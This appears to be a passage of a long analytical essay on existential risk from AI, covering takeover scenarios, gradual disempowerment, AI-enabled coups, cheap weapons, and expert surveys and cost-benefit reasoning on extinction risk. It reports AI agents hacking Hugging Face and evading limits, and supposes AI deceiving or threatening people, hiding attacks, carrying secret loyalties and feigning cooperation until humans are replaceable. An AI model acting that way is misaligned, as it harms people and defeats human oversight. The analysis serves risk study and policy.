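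Hacking is the most immediate of these advantages, since AI agents have already broken into real systems. People can disconnect or repair a compromised computer, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems within three days of its end. But OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. A more capable system that tried to hide might go undetected for much longer.

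An AI system without a body could get people to act for it by hiring, deceiving or threatening them, and they might never know who they were working for. Russell suggested to AFP that an out-of-control AI might persuade people to start a nuclear war, hack into early warning systems, or use robots to make and spread new pathogens. Deceiving one employee is much easier than getting past a military procedure that requires several people to agree, and people become more suspicious once they discover a deception.

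The strongest reason to doubt a near-term takeover is that AI depends on human industry. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them need human workers. Until machines can maintain themselves, a system that killed everyone would soon stop running and so fail at any long-term goals it had. This dependence is much weaker protection against disempowerment, because a system that controlled people could keep them working.

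Rival AI systems could also help to prevent a takeover. Developers could use some systems to watch others, and the owners of a competing system would have strong reasons to resist domination. But systems trained in similar ways may have the same faults, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared models and infrastructure could cause simultaneous failures. About 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack in July, but it went ahead anyway. Systems designed to detect and report such behaviour might do better.

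Human countermeasures make extinction especially hard to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a complete account of extinction must explain how the harm begins, how it spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why no survivors adapt. People live in many places and circumstances, so a disaster that destroyed most cities could still leave survivors. They also point out that human control can remain adequate even when AI abilities grow faster than it does, if existing safeguards have enough margin. But a gap that isn't growing could already be unsafe.

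Russell doubts that we can judge our defences so confidently. He says that if chimpanzees were asked how humans could wipe them out, they probably couldn't give all the right answers, and that a superintelligence might likewise find methods we don't understand. This is a good reason not to treat any list of defences as complete, but it doesn't show that an easy method exists. Even a superintelligence would need time and materials to build a weapon. The comparison is also hard to test, because a sceptic can't rebut a route to takeover that nobody has specified.

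The argument that an AI takeover could succeed is therefore much stronger for a future in which AI already runs laboratories, factories and power grids than for the present. Companies have an incentive to build that future, because automation saves them money. A misaligned AI that understood its dependence on people would have good reason to cooperate until they had built the machines and software that could replace them.

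## Existential risks that need no AI takeover

Humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system turned against it. People might gradually hand control to AI systems, or a small group might use obedient ones to take control from everyone else. AI might also help invent weapons so cheap that civilization could not survive them. These dangers matter even to people who reject the argument about power-seeking AI. Each is an existential risk only if the result would be permanent, which is often the hardest part to establish.

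### Gradual disempowerment

Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not run without people. If AI could do the work people do better and more cheaply, institutions would lose this reason to serve them.

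The change might start in the economy. A bank that employs human loan officers could lose customers to one whose software decides in seconds, so it would have to automate or shrink. As other firms did the same, wages would fall as a share of income. Governments would come to depend on automated companies for revenue and could staff their ministries and armies with machines, so they would have less reason to care what citizens want. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and both affect the economy.

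This outcome could happen without anyone intending it, because competition would replace those who hold back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with machines. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

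States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. They need few taxpayers, and many of them give citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway still needs workers and soldiers, so it only partly tests what would happen if a state needed neither.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which come from a sudden, dire event, from "accumulative" ones, in which less severe harms build up until society collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's main scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each would leave society less able to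 cope with the next shock.

Gradual disempowerment is also accumulative, but it need not end in collapse. The economy could keep growing while people lost their influence over it. This makes disempowerment harder to notice than Kasirzadeh's scenario, and perhaps more likely to be permanent. Survivors might rebuild after a collapse, but a prosperous system that no longer needed people could last indefinitely.

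### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that both accounts describe a society that moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that increases the danger but omit feedback that would slow its growth, such as protest, regulation and political conflict. New technologies have often provoked resistance, and local opponents have already stopped some American data centres. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

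This objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but it applies mainly to the early stages, when people still have leverage. Resistance has often worked because people could withhold something that others needed. A general strike is powerful when production stops without workers, and would be much weaker if machines did the work.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a stronger objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that someone will still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money would also still decide which films, news and AI companions succeed. Davidson therefore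 expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by all humans. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

Kulveit replied that owning something on paper does not guarantee control over it, since property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter, who agreed with Kulveit, added that people who lose their savings are in much more trouble if they can't earn a wage. Kulveit also thinks that a government's AI would serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Culture also shapes what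 consumers want, so their spending may not keep culture in line with their interests.

Another participant pointed out a weakness in the comparison with kings. The subjects of Charles I and Louis XVI fought and beheaded them, so these kings did not lose power unnoticed. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. If this is the right comparison, AI would gain power through something closer to an ordinary takeover.

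In his original post, Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. In this scenario, people compete by using AI systems that give their owners a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99% of it to worthless activities. Social pressure leads people to adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies sell AI that flatters people instead of warning them. Davidson found the scenario coherent. But his rough guess, after a couple of days' work, was that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved technical alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

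Matthew Barnett, responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and most people don't regard that as a tragedy. But their power passed to other people, who had interests of their own. The comparison works only if the machines that replace us have lives that matter, and even then people who value human self-government would object.

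### When a gradual loss becomes permanent

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how delegating decisions to machines could become irreversible. Institutions come to treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step, so they remove it. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the machines' decisions, and eventually cannot go back to making those decisions themselves.

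This is a hypothesis about future institutions, and people can interrupt the process. Airlines, for example, automate most flying but still make pilots practise flying by hand. A society could pay officials to practise governing without AI, though this would cost more if its rivals did not.

Davidson thinks we can wait before doing much about gradual disempowerment, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have AI to help them respond. Waiting is reasonable while voters, owners and officials still have leverage. But each step may look harmless, and each makes the next harder to reverse. The loss of leverage would become permanent once people could no longer stop production, remove their rulers or run essential services themselves. Governments could watch for these changes long before anyone knew whether the process would end in catastrophe.

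### Seizure of power by a small group

In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused orders to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Even dictators depend on people who might disobey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on rulers by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they need. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

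Forethought's summary gives three reasons for concern. Institutions might build AI workforces that are loyal only to the person at the top. Someone might train AI systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve that person. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

People could use AI to seize power in several ways. Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) distinguishes a military coup, in which plotters turn existing forces against the government, from a private group building its own AI-controlled army. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This would be the hardest to recognise, because a government could present each step as ordinary modernisation. Suppose a president uses AI to replace the staff of the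 tax office, then the police, and finally the units that guard the capital. Each replacement might save money and work well, but after the last one the president might be able to carry out an unlawful order without anyone else's consent.

One objection is that democracies would not be so careless. Armies already have rules against obeying unlawful orders, and developers could train military AI to refuse them, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Courts, rival companies and other branches of government would also have their own AI and strong reasons to resist.

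These safeguards could work, but they depend on whoever controls the training. A leader with enough authority could order a version without the restrictions. A system with a secret loyalty might also pass ordinary tests, because it would behave normally until it received a particular instruction. If that system then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The safeguards are much stronger if several independent groups can inspect the systems and none can change them alone.

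AI could help a dictatorship founded by a coup to last. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, supporters defect, the public rebels or another country intervenes, and AI could weaken most of these threats. Loyal machines would not defect, and they could suppress a rebellion and keep following the founder's instructions after the founder's death. Foreign powers would remain a threat unless the regime had overwhelming superiority or its rivals were similar dictatorships that left one another alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a decisive advantage in AI could replace the system of separate states with a hierarchy under one of them. A coup inside that state could then have permanent consequences for everyone.

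A coup might also make an AI takeover easier. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to check it. If the AI had hidden goals, it might then take power from the new dictator.

### Inventions that make mass destruction cheap

Nuclear weapons require rare materials, large factories and many skilled workers, so only states have built them. Nobody knew in advance that they would be so hard to build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines scientists discovering that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between sheets of glass. Governments could not ban glass, metal and electricity, and some people would use the method.

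Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

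Making mass destruction easier raises the risk by increasing the number of people who can cause it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in any year one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If only 10,000 specialists know how, we should expect one attack a century. If all eight billion people can do it, we should expect 8,000 attempts a year, and police who stop 99% of them would still miss 80.

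Advanced AI could make such a discovery more likely by speeding up research, and could give ordinary people help that now requires a team of experts. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favour attackers over defenders, for instance by enabling states or small groups to invent new biological weapons. States might also be more tempted to launch a surprise attack if AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, because the enemy might then be unable to retaliate.

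The main objection is that AI will help defenders too. It could speed up vaccine development, repair insecure software and detect attacks sooner. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Also, none of humanity's many inventions has yet been a black ball.

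Bostrom answers that this record may simply reflect luck, since nobody chose the laws of physics that make nuclear weapons difficult to build. Defenders also have to manufacture and distribute what they invent. A vaccine designed in a day might still take months to reach billions of people, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself. But some defences, such as filtering the air in buildings, work against many pathogens at once, and societies can install them before an attack. Whether attack or defence would win is uncertain and may differ between technologies. Fearon's reassurance may also come too late in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could lead a government to launch its own weapons early.

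A black ball in Bostrom's sense need not cause an existential catastrophe. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. The damage would be permanent if the technology killed everyone, or if survivors rediscovered it and collapsed again each time they rebuilt. Never advancing beyond that point would be an example of what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. But survivors might learn to control the technology, so repeated collapse is far from certain.

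### Why the remedies conflict

The policies that would do most against one of these dangers can make another worse.

| Policy | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power | Cheap mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control of AI and dangerous research | Could limit competition, but leaves citizens with less leverage | Increases the risk | Reduces the risk |
| Wide access to powerful AI | Leaves competitive pressure in place | Reduces the risk | Increases the risk |
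| AI that obeys its user perfectly | Does not prevent it | Increases the risk | Increases the risk |
| People kept in essential jobs | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk | Has little effect, and may slow the response |

The clash is clearest over central control. Bostrom considers what it would take to survive a technology as cheap as his imaginary bomb, and describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials intervene when software detects a threat. He presents this as a possibility to examine and acknowledges the danger of tyranny. Such a system might prevent thousands of attacks, but it would also give anyone who captured it almost everything they needed to stay in power, including advance warning of every conspiracy against them.

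If many independent groups had powerful AI, a would-be dictator would face opponents with similar abilities, but every additional group with access might include someone who wants to build a weapon. Wider access could also intensify a race between developers, which would put more pressure on each of them to replace people with AI.

Perfect obedience would solve much of the misalignment problem, but an AI that does exactly what it is told will help a terrorist or a usurper as readily as anyone else. Training it to refuse harmful orders would help against both, but whoever decides which orders count as harmful gains power. A system that can refuse its operators might also be harder to correct if its judgement is wrong.

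Obedient AI would also not guarantee that humanity avoids gradual disempowerment, although some researchers think it nearly would. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argued in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that the scenario is implausible if developers can cheaply align individual systems with their designers' intentions, because people could ask their AI whether they were about to lose control and what to do about it. Another participant replied that an AI which satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. It will reassure people who want reassurance and raise profits for companies that want them, even if many such requests together lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen.

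According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of humans. Davidson fears that this could go too far. People are often selfish and incompetent, and if AI were truly aligned and more capable, he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let it make decisions. Giving human officials a veto can help them stop a coup, but it can also delay the response to an epidemic.

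Some measures avoid the worst of these conflicts. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences without giving anyone military power. Governments can divide control of powerful AI among several bodies and strictly limit emergency powers. But if a weapon were as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, these measures would not be enough. A government would then have to choose between much more surveillance and a much greater risk of attack, and its choice should depend partly on how likely it thinks each option is to end in disaster.

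## How likely the catastrophe is, and whether estimates can guide policy

Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at 5% and later at more than 10%, while the superforecasters who reviewed his report put it at 1%. Other published estimates run from far below 0.1% to near certainty. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions, such as how likely extinction is by 2100 and how likely any permanent loss of human power is at any date.

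### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 people. One question asked for the probability, with no time limit, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

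Other respondents saw different wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, three of the four versions had medians of 5% and one had a median of 10%. The higher figure came from a version that asked only about catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. That is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of the answers were imprecise.

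AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, only about two points higher than before. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this range that the field can't agree on anything.

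The survey has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about one in ten) and analysed 1,580 of them. In 2023 it found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people may still have been more likely to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on. The answers also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

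Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked the similar question of when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys, along with the chance that the surveys overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

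Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the discussion began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

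### Forecasting tournaments and panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters and specialists in various risks. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the domain experts gave 3%.

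The organisers could not pay people for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded other things, including persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and correct guesses about what other participants would say. Astral Codex Ten finds this a reasonable answer to the worry about incentives. A more serious weakness is that the "experts" were not mainly AI researchers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He also thought that 59 questions left too little time for the important disagreements about AI.

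In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel that included AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The Greek news site Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article, reports that the median AI expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

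A looser definition of catastrophe gives much higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses above $100 billion, a threshold that one disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would meet.

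| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.4% |
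| FRI experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 5% |

The superforecasters' 2026 estimate is higher than their 2022 estimate largely because it covers a less extreme outcome. In the 2022 tournament, they put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2.1%. Four years of fast AI progress seem to have changed their view very little.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI wanted to know why people who had heard each other's arguments still disagreed so much. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI was very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts suggested by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so their estimates don't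 represent expert opinion.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their minds.

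Misunderstanding was probably not the cause, as each side could summarise the other's case well. Nor did they disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive. Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they differed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field;
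- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

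These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group noted that more intelligent species, above all humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics typically found such arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but were willing to change their estimates if real systems showed dangerous abilities.

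FRI also asked which events before 2030 would most reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the most informative questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents really did evade their limits, and by their own standard the sceptics should give that some weight. But METR didn't report that the agents had tried to resist shutdown.

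### What insiders believe

Several people who work on AI have recently estimated the risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary shortened this period to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, shortened it to "by 2030". Ten years from his statement would be 2036, so both versions allow less than half the time he did.

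Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared human survival to a coin toss but gave no date, in an interview reported by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the view that an overthrow could come that soon is an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most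 of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

These are statements of belief, and nobody has published a calculation behind them. They show that some people who know the technology well are frightened by it, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Irving and Nanda spoke to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that recruited interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Many of the people giving high estimates also know one another and read the same arguments, so ten similar estimates from them are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

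Language models' estimates are an extreme example of estimates that depend on earlier ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The models' median matched the researchers' latest median, but according to the paper, the models were probably repeating published polls they had seen in training.

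### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI have no past cases, tested theory or relevant forecasting record to support them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the frequency of past fires, and astronomers can use a well-tested theory of how objects move to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. A forecaster with neither can at least point to a long record of predictions that others have scored.

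The FRI project illustrates the first problem. The sceptics compared AI with earlier technologies, and the concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. The two comparisons give very different probabilities, and no data can settle which is right. As for theory, the power-seeking theorems don't give a probability that real systems will try to take over, let alone succeed.

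The third problem is that even reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence about which group was right. The sceptics gave this outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only about 1.25 to 1. Someone who had found both groups equally credible should then be about 56% confident in the sceptics. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the tournament, where the gap between 0.4% and 3% is so small that survival would be almost no evidence of who was right.

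AI researchers may also be the wrong people to ask. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the usual extinction scenarios depend on facts outside AI, such as whether anyone could make a virus that kills everybody, or how well societies resist domination. Someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of either. He also says the danger is badly defined, and asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to human extinction.

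One reply is that a government can't avoid using a probability, because officials who set the risk aside as unmeasurable will make the same decisions as if it were zero. Critics can answer that this would oblige governments to act against every imaginable disaster. But the risk from AI, unlike most of those disasters, is backed by a detailed argument, some experiments and the concern of many specialists. These are reasons to give it some weight, although they don't determine how much.

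Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to low estimates. An estimate of 0.12% rests on no better data than one of 20%, so a government that distrusts both can't treat the lower one as the safe default. Even a low probability can be a serious risk. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, as the median superforecaster thought, the expected number of deaths is about 800,000.

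Low estimates are also easy to misuse because some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, as a reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out. Citing their optimism as a reason not to restrict it would be circular. A policymaker needs to know how large the risk would be without the policy, which most surveys don't measure.

The objection is therefore convincing against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, or whose decision would change if the figure were 7%. It is much weaker against a decision that would be the same for every plausible estimate.

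### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Forecasters have often underestimated AI on the questions where they have been scored. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4 had already cost $63 million by early 2023, according to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten. The experts in that tournament expected that by 2045 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. The superforecasters expected this by 2060. Within a year of the tournament, both dates looked late.

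AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. The year by which they gave machines even odds of being better than people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Forecasters may still be too cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR's other measure, for 50% success, has recently grown tenfold a year. If the 80% measure grew at the same rate, it would reach about six hours.

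People who underestimated AI progress are not necessarily underestimating the risk of extinction. The two camps in the FRI project agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and disagreed mainly about what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how society would respond. Being wrong about the cost of training a model is weak evidence that someone is wrong about any of these. When FRI asked the tournament's superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate.

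The superforecasters' mistakes justify raising their estimate somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems, and the 2026 panel's estimates doubled when FRI told panelists to assume faster progress. But the mistakes aren't a reason to use Hubinger's number instead, because nobody has tested his ability to forecast catastrophes either.

### When a tenfold dispute changes the decision

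Suppose that a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss L. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit is p × f × L. The measure is worth taking if this is more than C, so the condition is

p > C / (f × L)

A decision-maker doesn't need to know p, only whether it is above or below this threshold.

In a hypothetical case, the catastrophe would cause a loss (L) of $100 trillion, and each of three measures would remove a fraction (f) of 1% of the risk, so f × L is $1 trillion. If one adviser puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% and another puts it at 5%, each measure is worth $5 billion by the first estimate and $50 billion by the second.

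| Cost of the measure | Threshold for p | Adviser who says 0.5% | Adviser who says 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Take it | Take it |
| $20 billion | 2% | Reject it | Take it |
| $100 billion | 10% | Reject it | Reject it |

The dispute changes the decision only for measures that cost between $5 billion and $50 billion. The advisers can agree to adopt the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without settling their dispute about AI. A second reader of Hanania's article argued similarly that governments should adopt much the same policy whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in either case they should try to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude.

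That is true of cheap measures, but when estimates differ more widely, more decisions depend on which one is used. By the same calculation, FRI's sceptics, at 0.12%, would pay up to $1.2 billion for one of these measures, and the concerned group, at 20%, would pay up to $200 billion. Both would pay for the $1 billion measure, but only the concerned group would pay for the $20 billion and $100 billion ones.

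An official who can't choose between the two advisers could average their estimates. With equal weight on each, p is 2.75%, which is enough to justify the $20 billion measure. In practice, this average supports much the same policy as 5% would, so doubt about which adviser is right is not a reason to act on the lower number. But averaging gives extreme estimates a lot of influence. If the official gave even 5% weight to someone who put the risk at 50%, that estimate alone would contribute 2.5 points to the average. Officials therefore have to decide whose estimates deserve any weight, which is hard because the evidence for all of them is poor.

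The fraction f matters as much as p, but researchers almost never ask about it in surveys. If each measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, all the thresholds would be ten times as high. The $1 billion measure would then have a threshold of 1%, and the advisers would disagree about that one too. A measure might even increase the risk. Central control of AI, for example, could do so if a would-be dictator seized it. In that case f is negative, and a higher estimate of p makes the measure look worse.

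## How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Whether existential risk from AI should be a priority depends on how large the risk is, how much a policy would reduce it, and what the policy would cost. The example of the two advisers used an invented figure for the loss from a catastrophe, but governments have a standard way to value lives, which they already use in decisions about roads, medicines and pollution.

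### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Officials use the value of a statistical life to compare money with safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures close to this, which they estimate mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

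Suppose a policy cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, that saves 340,000 lives in expectation (340 million × 0.001), worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so people who disagree about the size of the risk can agree on the policy's value if they agree on how much it cuts the risk. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05% can't believe that any policy would cut it by 0.1 points.

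The method becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Most people could afford $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance and $1 million to avoid a 10% chance, which is far more than most of them have. For large risks, simple multiplication therefore overstates what a population would pay.

It is also unclear how to count deaths that would all happen together. Road safety measures save a fairly predictable number of people each year, while the policy in the example has a 99.9% chance of making no difference and a 0.1% chance of saving everyone. Some people would not treat the two as equivalent even if they saved the same expected number of lives. The method may also undervalue preventing extinction, because workers who accept a dangerous job for extra pay expect their children and their country to survive them.

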